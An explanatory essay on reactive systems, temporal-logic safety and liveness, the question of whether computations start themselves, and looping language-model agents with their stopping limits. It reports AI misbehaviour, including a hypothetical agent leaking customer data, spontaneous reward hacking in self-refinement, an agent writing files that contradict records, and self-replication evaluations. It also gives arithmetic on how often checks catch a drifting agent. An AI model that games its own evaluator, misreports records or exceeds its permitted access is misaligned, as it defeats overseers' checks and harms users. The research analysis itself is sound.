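The formula *y* = *x*² fully specifies a program that squares a number. Given *x* = 4, the program should return 16, and a tester can check this without knowing the intermediate steps.

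Reactive programs have no final answer to check. Harel, Lachover and colleagues (1990) argued in *STATEMATE*, a paper on software for designing these programs, that listing the outputs for given inputs does not adequately describe a reactive program, because what matters is how inputs and outputs relate over time. For example, opening an elevator's doors is dangerous unless the elevator has stopped at a floor.

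Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, made this idea precise. They represent one possible history of a program as an infinite sequence of states,

*s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃, …,

and define a property as a set of such histories. A program has the property if every history it can produce belongs to the set. If a program does end, they can repeat its last state forever, so the same mathematics covers both kinds. To write properties down, they use temporal logic, a language with operators for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇) in place of clock times.

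### Safety and liveness

The textbook *Design Methods for Reactive Systems* calls the elevator controller a "ubiquitous" example. Pnueli specified one with two rules:

□ ¬(doors open ∧ moving)

□ (request for floor 5 → ◇ (at floor 5 ∧ doors open))

The rule that the doors are never open while the elevator is moving is a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens. The rule that after any request for floor 5 the elevator eventually stands there with its doors open is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens. Manna and Pnueli credit this division to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport.

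*Safety and Liveness* (Tripakis, 2019) formally defines safety and liveness properties. Any history that breaks a safety property has a "bad prefix", a finite opening stretch that no continuation can repair. Any finite opening stretch can be continued in a way that satisfies a liveness property. A monitor can therefore sound an alarm the moment an elevator moves with its doors open, but a wait on floor 5, however long, doesn't by itself prove that the elevator will never come.

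"Safety" is a technical term here, and a ban on sending email on Sundays is as much a safety property as a ban on releasing a toxin. Computer Things, a newsletter on programming, says that a system satisfies all safety properties if it does nothing. This is true of bans but not of deadlines. "Reply within an hour" is also a safety property, because once an hour has passed without a reply, nothing the system does later can undo the violation.

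Manna and Pnueli describe a similar problem in preventing two processes from using a shared resource at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource meets this requirement, so the designer must also require that every process that requests the resource eventually gets it. The argument that chatbots are safe because they do nothing between requests has the same weakness, since a system's inactivity is no evidence about what it does when it is active.

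### Who sets the pace

Gérard Berry (2000), in *The Esterel v5 Language Primer*, a guide to a programming language for control software, divided programs further. He kept the transformational class, with payroll programs and compilers among his examples, and split the rest by whether the computer or its environment sets the pace. In an interactive system, such as a database, the computer sets the pace, and users get the services they request when the system can deliver them. In a reactive system, the environment sets the pace and the program has to keep up, as a chemical plant's controller must when the pressure changes. Berry added that a large system never falls entirely into one class. A bank, for instance, has transformational payroll programs, interactive databases and reactive cash machines.

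Halbwachs (1993), in *Synchronous Programming of Reactive Systems*, traces the idea of a reactive system to Harel and Pnueli and to earlier work by Berry, but researchers never settled on one meaning of the term. Manna and Pnueli count operating systems as reactive, while Berry and Halbwachs call them interactive. The broader sense, which covers every system that keeps interacting, is more useful for most AI assistants because few of them have to respond as fast as a machine requires.

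Berry's narrower sense helps separate what sets a system's pace from what starts its work. A chat service is interactive by his definition, since requests wait until the server has capacity. A model that screens card payments is reactive, because it must approve or block each one before the shop's terminal times out. Customers start the work in both cases. Berry describes reactive systems as "purely input-driven", so calling a system reactive does not imply that it acts unasked.

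He also expected the two classes to differ in predictability. An airplane's controls should always respond the same way to the same sequence of inputs, whereas a shared computer may give different results depending on what its other users are doing. He warned that debugging unpredictable systems "can be a nightmare", because a fault may not recur. With language models, this problem can arise even in a single call, because software picks each token from a probability distribution.

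### One call and a whole inbox

Although none of these computer scientists was writing about language models, their distinction applies to such models with little change. A single call to a model is transformational, so a tester can judge the reply against the prompt, much as Pnueli judged *y* against *x*. However, it is harder to define a good summary than to define *x*².

In a conversation, a mailbox or a code repository, the same model is one component of a reactive program. Each reply affects what comes next, because the user answers it, a colleague acts on the email, or a test gives a different result. Manna and Pnueli held that when a system has several interacting parts, each part needs to be studied in terms of its interaction with the others, whatever the system's overall purpose. In these settings, the requirements cover the history of the interaction as well as the individual reply.

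Who starts each call doesn't affect whether a program keeps interacting. A mailbox assistant that runs only when its owner presses a button changes the mailbox just as much as one that a timer starts, and each run begins with the mailbox as the last run left it. The mailbox keeps the sent messages, deleted messages and replies, even though the model stores nothing between runs.

A program can end and still need requirements of this kind. The coding agent that fixes failing tests stops when the tests pass, so it looks transformational, with broken code as the input and working code as the output. But one such agent might repair the bug directly, while another first copies customer data to a public website to get help. If both return identical code, only a rule about what happens during the run can distinguish them. Interaction during a run therefore matters more than whether the run ends.

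### Twenty emails a day

Suppose that a company gives its assistant a strict rule, never to send more than 20 emails in a day. If *n* is the number of emails that the assistant has sent since midnight, the rule is the safety property

□ (*n* ≤ 20).

A tester gives the assistant a typical request, "Move my meeting with Dana to Thursday and tell the client," and the assistant sends one email to Dana and one to the client. Both messages are accurate, the request justifies both, and two is far below 20. The tester tries hundreds of other requests, each in a fresh session, and the assistant passes every test, never sending more than two emails per request.

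One Tuesday, 15 such requests come in. After the tenth, *n* is 20 and the assistant is still within the limit. The eleventh takes *n* to 22, and by evening it is 30. The bad prefix ends with the 21st email, because nothing the assistant does afterward can unsend it. An examiner who read the 15 exchanges separately would approve them all, because the 21st email was as justified as the first and the violation appears only when the exchanges are taken as a sequence.

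Tests of whole days would reveal the problem where more tests of single replies wouldn't, but nobody could run them all. With 100 kinds of request, there are 100¹⁵, or 10³⁰, ways to fill a day with 15 of them. Parunak's agents had too many combinations to check for much the same reason. Manna and Pnueli describe a proof method that avoids going through every sequence. The prover shows that the property holds at the start and that each action preserves it. At midnight *n* is 0, so the rule holds. Sending an email raises *n* by 1, which preserves the rule only if *n* was below 20 beforehand. The proof fails at this step unless the scaffold checks that *n* < 20 before each email and blocks the email otherwise. If the check is reliable, the rule holds for all 10³⁰ days, whatever the model outputs.

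A tester could put the current count in the prompt and see whether the model stops at 20, but passing that test doesn't guarantee that the limit holds, because the count must also be correct when each email is sent. If *n* is 19 when two runs start almost together, one at the user's request and one because a message has arrived, they can both read 19 and send an email, bringing the total to 21. Pnueli had allowed for this kind of interference in 1977, in which one program changes a value after another has fetched it but before the other has stored its result. To prevent it, the scaffold must let only one run at a time check the count and send, which is again a rule about how runs fit together rather than about single replies.

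A scaffold that blocked all email would also satisfy the limit, so the company needs a liveness property too. It might require that every email the assistant prepares eventually goes out, with any surplus waiting for the next day. If the assistant prepares 30 emails a day and sends 20 in order, every email is eventually sent, but the queue grows by 10 a day, and the last email from day 100 goes out on day 150. If the company then adds a 24-hour deadline, it can't meet both the deadline and the limit at this volume, so it has to relax one of them or have the assistant turn requests away. This conflict wouldn't be visible in any single reply either.

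### An elevator and a self-prompting agent in one class

The view gives a good explanation of why evaluating single responses is not enough, and the explanation applies to query-driven systems as well. A person at a keyboard could have typed all 15 requests. It offers much less guidance on who may start a program. In the diagrams that Harel and colleagues use, an arrow between two states has a label of the form

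event [condition] / action.

If the event occurs while the condition holds, the program moves to the new state and performs the action. The event may come from outside, such as a person pressing a button, or it may be an action in another part of the program. The notation uses the same kind of arrow for both. Ostroff (1994), in *Specifying and Verifying Real-Time Reactive Systems in TTM/RTTL*, calls some transitions "spontaneous", which means only that the event may happen at any time or never, as with a device failure, and does not imply initiative.

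Reactive systems range from elevator controllers to agents that write their own next prompt, in which one mistake can lead to another. Pnueli considered living things an especially clear case and applied the same methods to a worm's development, after another researcher had used them on immune cells. Classifying a system as reactive helps engineers decide how to write its requirements, but it hardly helps them judge how dangerous the system is.

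A defender of the view could reply that the requirements for the elevator and the agent should capture the difference between them. This is reasonable, but it assumes that someone can write those requirements. An elevator has a few floors, buttons and doors, so engineers can list what must never happen. For an agent with access to email and the web, engineers can count the messages it sends, but they can't use the rule "never mislead a customer" until they have a test for what counts as misleading. Manna and Pnueli worried that designers who list properties one at a time may leave out something essential. Pnueli later warned that even a completely verified program is "only as good as its specification".

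Temporal logic can at least express a rule about initiation. A drinks machine should never release more drinks than customers have paid for, and a company could similarly require that an assistant never start more runs than people have requested:

□ (runs ≤ requests).

A chat window satisfies this rule, but a heartbeat soon breaks it. The logic doesn't justify adopting the rule, and the company still has to decide what counts as a request. If it counts a stored instruction to summarize the mail every morning as one request, the second morning's run breaks the rule. If it counts a new request each day, the assistant could follow the rule and still run for years after its owner has forgotten about it.

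## The objection that no computation starts itself

Parunak defined an agent as having a process that runs without a call from outside, and an obvious reply is that no computer has ever run such a process. The argument goes like this:

1. A processor executes an instruction only because something made it do so: a tick of its clock signal, an earlier instruction, or an interrupt, which is a signal that makes the processor break off and run other code.
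2. If a timer sent the interrupt, someone set the timer.
3. Every run therefore goes back to something outside the system, and in the end to a person.
4. A system that started itself would need a run with no such history.
5. So "self-initiated" describes nothing, and a scheduled assistant is a chat window with a longer delay.

### Lovelace, Turing and the piano string

The idea behind the argument is older than electronic computers. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer controlled by punched cards. The engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account in French. Ada Lovelace translated it and added long notes, written in close collaboration with Babbage, and the English version came out in 1843. In one note she warned readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine, writing that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything"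 and could do whatever people knew how to order it to do.

Lovelace was writing about where ideas come from, not about what starts a calculation. She added that the engine could follow mathematical analysis but could not anticipate new truths. She also saw that a single order could cover many operations. The engine could turn its cards back and repeat a group of operations, so three cards could replace 330 in one problem with ten equations. The people who gave the order didn't need to work out the answer first.

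In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace's remark fitted the machines of her time but didn't rule out later machines that could learn. He listed "have initiative" among the things people said no machine would ever do. He thought they were mostly generalizing from the machines they had seen, which had little storage and each did one narrow job.

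Turing answered the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone by saying that machines often surprised him, because he rarely worked out in full what to expect from them. He thought people who find this impossible assume that anyone who knows a fact also knows all its consequences. This is a good reply to the idea that programmers foresee all the results of their instructions, but a weaker one to the claim that no computation starts itself, since dice also surprise people and nobody credits them with initiative.

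Turing came closer to the question of what starts a run when he compared a machine to a piano string struck by a hammer. A person puts an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls silent. He then described an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance can grow until it destroys the pile. Turing asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" in the same way, with one idea leading to a whole theory.

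Simple arithmetic shows how large the difference is. If each idea leads on average to *r* further ideas, and *r* is less than 1, the expected total from one idea is

1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *r*).

The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9, and 100 when it is 0.99. When *r* is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Each case begins with a single idea from outside, so the outside start doesn't determine how far the process will go. Turing didn't claim that the comparison proved anything about machines.

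### A 7 o'clock job, traced to the hardware

An example makes the claims about clocks and timers easier to judge. In March, a woman stores an instruction to summarize her mail every morning at 7, and one morning in October the summary arrives as usual.

The model ran because a scaffold sent it a prompt. The scaffold sent the prompt because a scheduling program had found that a job was due. Until then, the scheduling program had been inactive, since it had set the operating system to wake it at 7. Shortly before 7, the operating system had loaded a number into a hardware timer, which counts pulses from an oscillator. When the count ran out, the timer sent an interrupt, and the processor jumped to code that the operating system had registered for that interrupt at boot. This code marked the scheduling program as ready to run. The pulses came from a quartz crystal, which vibrates at a steady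 rate when a circuit applies a voltage to it.

The objection is right that nothing in this chain started itself. The clock signal keeps the processor running, but it doesn't explain why the summary began at 7. A 3-gigahertz processor gets three billion ticks a second whether it is summarizing mail or playing a film.

The claim that someone set the timer is also only loosely true. The operating system loaded the number, based on a time the woman had chosen in March. When an assistant schedules its own next mailbox check for 7:05, no person has chosen the time. An objector can correctly reply that people wrote and started the software that chose it, but this shows only that people set up something that set the timer.

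The history also doesn't lead back to one person. It branches to the woman, the programmers who wrote the scheduler, the technician who switched on the server, and the workers at the power station. Some branches lead to the physics of quartz, or to a storm if a weather sensor is the trigger. To conclude that a person starts every run, the objector has to choose one branch and stop following it when it reaches a human being. There can be good reasons to do this, such as a company's need to know which user is accountable for a run. But these reasons come from the need to assign accountability, not from how the hardware works.

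### The same regress for people

If having earlier causes prevents a program from starting anything, it should prevent people from starting anything too. The woman stored her instruction in March for a reason, perhaps because she had missed an important email, and that reason had causes as well.

Strawson's *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (1994) sets out a regress of this kind. Strawson argues that when people act for a reason, what they do depends on how they are, mentally speaking. To be truly responsible for the act, they would have to be responsible for being that way, so they must have chosen it. But they could choose only by using principles they already had, such as preferences and values, which Strawson calls P1. To be responsible for P1, they must have chosen P1 using earlier principles, P2, and so on without end. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so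 he concludes that nobody is truly responsible. In a simpler version, he argues that heredity and early experience make people what they are at first, and that any later effort to change themselves depends on what they already are.

The objection can rest on the premise that an act counts as self-started only if the agent also produced the state that led to it. By that standard, no person or program can ever start anything. Even a person who presses Enter has not started the run, so neither "query-driven" nor "self-initiated" applies to any system.

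The objector could reply that people are special, and Strawson considers three defenses of human responsibility. Compatibilists say that people are responsible for an act as long as certain constraints, such as threats or compulsions, didn't cause it. Strawson answers that this is not the ultimate responsibility most people believe in. A compatibilist about machines would drop the demand for an uncaused start and judge an act by the kind of cause it had, a test that a program could pass or fail just as a person could.

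Libertarians such as the philosopher Robert Kane hold that some efforts of will are partly undetermined, which lets people shape their own characters. Strawson replies that if chance affects how such an effort turns out, the person is merely lucky. Similarly, a program that started at random moments would not be showing initiative. Chance also doesn't distinguish people from machines, because Turing recommended building a random element into learning machines, and language-model systems usually have one.

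The remaining defense is that each person has a self, separate from their character, that makes the final decision. Strawson answers that such a self would still decide as it does because of the way it is. If people had such selves and machines could not, the objector would have a real difference between them. But showing this would require an argument about selves, which facts about interrupts and timers cannot provide.

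Some philosophers reject the regress. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman calls Strawson's argument unpersuasive and unsound. He argues that common-sense ideas about responsibility seem to support the demand for self-creation in some places and contradict it in others. If people can be responsible without having created themselves, the fact that a program did not create itself is no reason to deny that it can start a run.

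Strawson also allows that people can be "proximally" responsible for something without being ultimately responsible for it. A similar distinction is enough for software, since the system's own earlier output can be the immediate source of the 7:05 check even if something else caused that output.

### The cause that triggers and the cause that structures

The question "What caused this run?" can have two correct answers. The philosopher Fred Dretske explained why in *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* (2004), using the example of a computer mouse. When someone moves the mouse and the cursor moves, the movement of the mouse is the triggering cause. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are the reason moving the mouse moves the cursor. Dretske was writing about human behavior, and he wanted to show that what people's mental states represent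 can help explain what they do, even though biological events trigger their movements.

The interrupt is the triggering cause of the morning summary, and the woman's stored instruction is one of the structuring causes. It is true that someone set the timer, as the objector says, and also that nobody asked for the summary that morning, but the first fact is about structure and the second is about the trigger. Which one matters depends on the purpose. Blocking the interrupt would stop one summary, but the woman would have to delete the instruction to stop them all.

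A system can also become one of its own structuring causes. If an OpenClaw agent adds "check the calendar" to its own checklist, that edit is part of why every later heartbeat leads to a calendar check. People built the agent and allowed it to edit the list, but none of them decided that a heartbeat should have this effect. With a fixed daily summary, by contrast, people arranged everything that determines what happens at 7.

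Training spreads the structuring causes even further. No engineer decides how a language model will respond to a particular customer's complaint. Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. This is a better answer to Lovelace than his remark about surprise, because people can order the training of a machine without knowing how to order what it will later do.

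### The thermostat and the tick

Ferreira classifies triggers by how much they determine in advance. A thermostat's temperature threshold determines whether the device will act, when it will act and what it will do, so Ferreira calls its behavior "triggered" rather than commanded or proactive. A clock tick that only wakes a system to assess its situation determines none of these. If the system then acts because of its assessment, Ferreira counts the behavior as proactive, even though a clock woke the system.

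Ferreira's account conflicts with the objector's view that a stored instruction is a delayed command. For Ferreira, an instruction is a command only if it comes from someone with authority over the system, tells the system to act, and calls for action now. A standing rule fails the last condition, so it "authorizes but does not command". Commanded and proactive behavior can also occur in the same run. For example, a system told to "send the report" acts on command when it sends the report, and proactively if it also points out a scheduling conflict.

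In Ferreira's formal version, a standing commitment, such as keeping an eye on a user's mail, becomes eligible for action when

λ > ϑ,

where λ measures how ready the commitment is to become behavior and ϑ is the bar it has to clear. A simple thermostat has a fixed bar, say 18 degrees. Ferreira's bar generally rises when an interruption would be costly or an action risky, and falls when the matter is urgent or waiting could do harm. To take invented numbers, a complaint that gives λ = 0.6 would clear a bar of 0.5 on a quiet morning, but not a bar of 0.8 while the user is giving a talk. Clearing the bar means only that the system should make a decision, and it may still decide to wait.

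The same hardware can start a run that resembles the thermostat or one that begins with a tick. The woman could store "send me a summary of my mail" or "tell me if anything in my mail needs my attention" for 7 o'clock, and the same crystal and interrupt would start either run. The first instruction produces a message every morning, while the second might produce nothing for a week and then a warning about an unpaid bill. In Ferreira's terms, the first run is close to the thermostat, although the model still decides what goes into the summary, and the second begins with a tick.

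A skeptic could say that the model is just a complicated thermostat, since its response also depends on its input and on settings that come from other people's work. The objection has some force, because a thermostat with a lower setting at night and a motion sensor already has a threshold that changes with the circumstances. Ferreira would answer that the device doesn't weigh considerations and that its response is wired in. But engineers could keep adding conditions and alternative responses, and it is hard to say at which addition the device would begin to judge. It would, however, become harder to predict along the way. The owner of a thermostat can list everything it will do, but the woman can't list the emails that will lead to a warning.

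### How long ago, how much, and where

So there is no absolute line between systems that start themselves and systems that don't. But people can still ask about any run how long ago a person acted, how much that act determined, and where the decision to act came from.

| Run | Last human act behind it | What that act fixed | Source of the decision to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reply to "summarize this email" | Seconds ago | The task and the time | The person |
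| A thermostat turns the heating on | Perhaps months ago | The temperature and the response | The person who set it |
| A stored summary at 7:00 | Perhaps months ago | The task and the time | The person who stored it |
| A heartbeat check leads to an alert | Perhaps months ago | How often to check, and roughly what for | The model's assessment during the run |
| A mailbox check that the model scheduled for 7:05 | When the user started the loop | The general task | The model's output in the run before |

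People can remain in control of a system long after they last acted. The thermostat's owner decided months ago everything the device does, whereas someone who typed "make my company profitable" a minute ago has decided almost nothing about what the system will do next. A rule requiring a fresh request before every run would stop the thermostat and let the second system start.

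## The view that a simple loop turns a query-driven model into a process that keeps itself going

If someone types "make my company profitable" into a chat window, the model gives one reply, perhaps a list of ideas, and stops. If the same sentence goes to an agent loop, the same model may work on it for hours. On this view, being query-driven is a property of the scaffold, not the model, and a programmer can remove it with a few lines of code. Karnofsky had already conceded to Tallinn that this would probably be easy.

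### The loop in eight lines

In the following pseudocode, each reply from the model has two parts, an action for the scaffold to carry out and a next task.

```
notes  = "Goal: find a restaurant in Leeds that can seat 40 on May 12."
prompt = "Choose a first task and do it."
repeat:
    reply  = model(notes + prompt)
    result = carry_out(reply.action)
    notes  = notes + reply + result
    prompt = reply.next_task
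until prompt is empty
```

On the first turn, the model receives the goal and the instruction to choose a task. It requests a web search for large restaurants in Leeds and gives "Check the size and availability of each one" as the next task. The scaffold runs the search, adds five names to the notes, and copies the model's sentence into the prompt.

On the second turn, the model receives that sentence as its instruction. Its reply contains a request for the five booking pages and the next task, "Compare the results and tell the user." The pages show that only one restaurant can seat 40 people on May 12.

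On the third turn, the reply's action is to send the user a message naming that restaurant. The next task is empty, so the loop ends.

A person wrote the first of these three prompts and the model wrote the other two. If the programmer replaced the last line with "forever", the scaffold would run a fourth turn, sending the notes with an empty prompt. A language model returns text for any input, so it might well return another task, such as comparing menus.

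### Why people remove the wait

A programmer can remove the wait for a request, but that doesn't show that anyone will. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues that users and markets will push people to do it. He writes that drivers want to be at their destination without driving, not to get good advice about routes, and that investors want money rather than excellent stock tips.

His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If a person takes up a share *h* of the time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

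1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*) / *s*).

Branwen's example is a trading program whose human overseer accounts for half the delay. With *h* = 0.5, the factor stays below 2, however fast the software becomes. The gain from removing the person also grows as the software improves. If an agent takes nine minutes over a task and a person then takes one minute to read the result and type the next prompt, removing the person saves a tenth of the time. If the agent becomes 100 times faster, it takes 5.4 seconds, and removing the person makes the process 12 times as fast.

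Human checks may also stop being worth the delay. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, strong players at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Branwen, human mistakes, including mouse slips, increasingly decided who won.

Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose what to look at, how long to compute and which data to learn from gets better answers. For example, the Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained. The argument also applies to a system that only answers questions, since an assistant that can search again after a poor first result will often give a better answer. Developers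 therefore have a reason to put a loop inside a single request, even if the system still runs only when asked.

Branwen offers a short proof that agents can't lose this competition with tools. An agent can always choose to do nothing except report, which makes it a tool, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when not to act, and enough time for the gains from its exploration to make up for the losses. A hospital or a bank may be unwilling to accept those losses, because an agent's mistakes while learning could do serious harm. He allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", though he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain. His reading list includes Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which he summarizes as arguing that narrow tools will win out economically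 anyway.

Branwen wrote most of this about systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. Language models learn mainly by predicting text, so they looked like natural tools. But Branwen says he considered the worry about agents appearing inside tools mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, could imitate agents after training only on prediction. A model that can continue a story about someone pursuing a goal can also fill in the "next task" line of a loop.

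### Auto-GPT, BabyAGI and what came after

In 2023, Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT and Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI, two open-source programs that ran language models in loops of this kind. *The Shadow Self* (2026) describes both as attempts to build agents that repeatedly generate goals, solve subtasks and "prompt themselves to take new actions". A user entered a goal, and the program supplied the later prompts.

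Looping programs such as Auto-GPT attracted more interest than their results justified. Yang, Yue and He (2023) noted in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* that Auto-GPT had a limited ability to deal with the real world and that its effectiveness remained in question. They improved its scores on simulated shopping and household tasks by adding suggestions from a second model that had learned from examples. Loops were also expensive to run. *MLAgentBench* (2023), a test of whether agents can run machine-learning experiments, allowed most agents, including Auto-GPT, 50 actions and five hours, but it limited runs with GPT-4 to 30 actions because of the cost of each call.

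A year later, a better model still couldn't complete tasks that took many steps. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on the model, covers tasks a system would need to do to copy itself or acquire resources, such as using a cloud account to set up an open-source language model. GPT-4o had suitable tools and managed some of the steps, but it completed none of the tasks in 100 trials. It also failed in all ten trials on a selection of machine-learning tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Yet it solved 95% of OpenAI's coding interview questions when it had 100 tries at each.

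By 2026, loops were doing work that GPT-4o could not. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that staff in London had to set up a model in an unfamiliar environment with unfamiliar constraints. Mythos Preview worked through the job step by step, fixing each error by looking at other environments, old code changes and documentation. This is a company's anecdote about its own product, and the task was similar in kind to the test GPT-4o failed but not the same. Anthropic also suggests an hourly Claude Code routine that looks for bug reports and runs until it has dealt with all of them, trying three solutions to each bug in parallel and having another agent judge them. Claude Code's larger workflows can start hundreds of agents. The core of a loop still fits in a few lines, so most of the progress since 2023 must have come from better models and from the tools and checks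 around them.

### What models do when nobody gives them a task

Auto-GPT's users supplied a goal. Several experiments have also removed the goal to see what a loop does when the model has only its own output to work from.

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) built a loop that fed each cycle's final output into the next. The agent could only store notes and send messages to a human operator, who otherwise stayed silent. Szeider ran six leading models of the time three times each, for ten cycles per run. Seven of the 18 runs turned into projects. In one, OpenAI's o3 designed an algorithm based on ant trails, wrote a simulation of it, and found four bugs in its own code. Four runs became experiments on the agent's own behavior, and the other seven became philosophical writing about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always produced projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always produced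 philosophy. No agent tried to keep running beyond its session or asked for more capabilities.

The prompt contributed a good deal to this, since it described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and required all activity to originate from the agent. Each model was also run only three times, and most ran with almost no randomness in token choice, which favors similar results, although Grok 4 produced all three patterns under that setting.

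In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) ran a much larger experiment and found far less activity. They gave ten models, mostly small or older ones, the working files of a public service, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The files contained problems that needed attention and changed only if the agent changed them. With open prompts such as "Do what you want," the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When the prompt asked for a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs, though they read the records in only half of them.

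In 80.3% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and continued until it reached the limit of 50 turns or ran out of time. In one typical run, a small Llama model spent 36 turns listing directories, created four empty ones, and wrote the same sort of placeholder file three times. The loop let these models run without waiting for a request but didn't give them a task, and in about a third of the open-ended runs the model wrote that it needed an instruction.

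Newer models may behave differently. With the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing," nine of the models worked on one of the outstanding problems in 3.1% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87%. In 35% of its runs, it also wrote a file that contradicted the records.

### Models in conversation with themselves

A loop can also consist of two copies of a model that answer each other. In 2025, Anthropic connected two instances of Claude Opus 4, gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom," and analyzed 200 conversations of 30 turns each. In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began discussing consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively, and by the 30th turn most were exchanging spiritual phrases, emoji or blank space. One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this pattern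 a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not trained the model to do this. An attractor is a state that a process tends to settle into from many starting points.

Even when automated safety tests gave the model a specific task or role, about 13% of interactions reached the same state within 50 turns. But when the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual phase. The longer transcripts therefore exist partly because a scaffold kept prompting the copies for another reply.

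Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2026 with several models, again running 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. The bliss state appeared in 32% of conversations with Opus 4.1 and in none from the 4.5 generation onward. With Opus 4.6, 57% of conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji. With Mythos Preview, 55% ended in coherent but circular talk about being unable to end the conversation. Some pairs began by inventing a small task, but the structure faded within a few turns.

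Other companies' models settle into patterns too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They converted each reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then compared the last replies. Each model's last replies were closer to one another, even across different topics, than to those of the most similar other model. This also held when the copies had neutral roles instead of opposing sides. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's tendencies. If a tendency grew by 10% a turn, it would be about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. Ko and Geiping consider the bliss state poorly understood overall.

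A loop can go wrong even with a clear goal if the model judges its own progress. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) used one language model as both editor and evaluator. The editor revised an essay, and the evaluator gave feedback and a rating, which the editor then tried to raise. Over repeated rounds the ratings rose, while the essays' quality, as judged by people, stayed level or fell. This is reward hacking, or raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. Its severity depended on the model's size and on how much context the two roles shared.

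### How fast a loop drifts

Simple arithmetic shows why small faults matter in a long loop. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 1% chance of leaving its task, and that nothing ever brings it back. The chance that it is still on task after *n* steps is

0.99^*n*,

which is 50% after 69 steps and 37% after 100.

Now add a check. One kind catches nine out of ten departures at once but never notices the others. This reduces the effective risk to 0.1% a step, so 90% of runs are on task after 100 steps. Another kind is much weaker at any given moment, with only a 10% chance at each step of noticing that the agent has strayed and bringing it back, but it gets a new chance at every step. If *x* is the share of runs on task, the share after one more step is

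0.99*x* + 0.1(1 − *x*).

This settles where departures and returns balance, at 0.1 / 0.11, or 91%.

| | On task after 100 steps | On task after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 37% | 0.004% |
| A check catches 90% of departures at once and never sees the rest | 90% | 37% |
| A check has a 10% chance at each step of ending a departure | 91% | 91% |

After 100 steps, the two checks look equally good. After 1,000, most runs using the check with a permanent blind spot have gone off task, while the weak but persistent check works as well as it did at 100. Even so, a run with the persistent check leaves its task about nine times in 1,000 steps, for an average of ten steps each time. An email sent during one of those periods can't be unsent, so the run may still break a rule that covers its whole history.

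The arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same at every step, which probably isn't true of real loops. A constant risk of 0.28% a turn would produce Claude Opus 4's 13% within 50 turns, and would give 24% after 100 turns. But the conversations built up to that state gradually, so the risk presumably rose as they went on, and the true figure for 100 turns could be well above 24%.

Pan and colleagues' result matters when choosing a check, because an evaluator that is the same model as the editor is likely to miss the same faults every time, and running it more often won't help much. Anthropic advises users to have code reviewed by a second agent with fresh context, which the main agent's reasoning won't influence. It also advises them to prefer criteria that a program can measure, such as the number of tests passed.

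### The line that ends the loop

These experiments all used loops with limits, set at ten cycles for Szeider, 30 turns for Anthropic, and 50 for Kozachek and Srivastava. Some runs ended sooner because the model chose to stop, but only where the scaffold gave it a way to do so. The main reply to the claim that a loop makes a model keep itself going is that a loop is ordinary software, and its programmer decides whether it has a stopping condition. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a paper on loops that fail to end, lists caps on turns, time, retries, spending and how deeply a program may call itself. LangChain, a popular kit for building agents, has a setting for the maximum number of iterations and warns that disabling it may cause infinite loops. OpenAI's kit raises an error when an agent exceeds its maximum number of turns. Claude Code's loops have an expiry date even when the model chooses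 when to run next.

People can limit what a loop does as well as how long it lasts. The agent in *GenericAgent* (2026) began a session once its user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and it chose its own tasks from built-in routines for inspection and self-improvement. Its policy allowed it to inspect, write reports, create tools and do reversible local maintenance, but not to make payments, publish anything externally or make destructive changes to the system.

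The reply works only if the limit covers the whole loop. Suppose an agent may take 20 turns per run, but a second program restarts it whenever it ends without success. The total number of turns then has no limit. If every run fails after 20 turns and ten minutes, the agent will have taken 1,440 turns after 12 hours. *When Agents Do Not Stop* attributes infinite loops to this sort of gap, in which no effective limit covers the path from a model's output back to its input.

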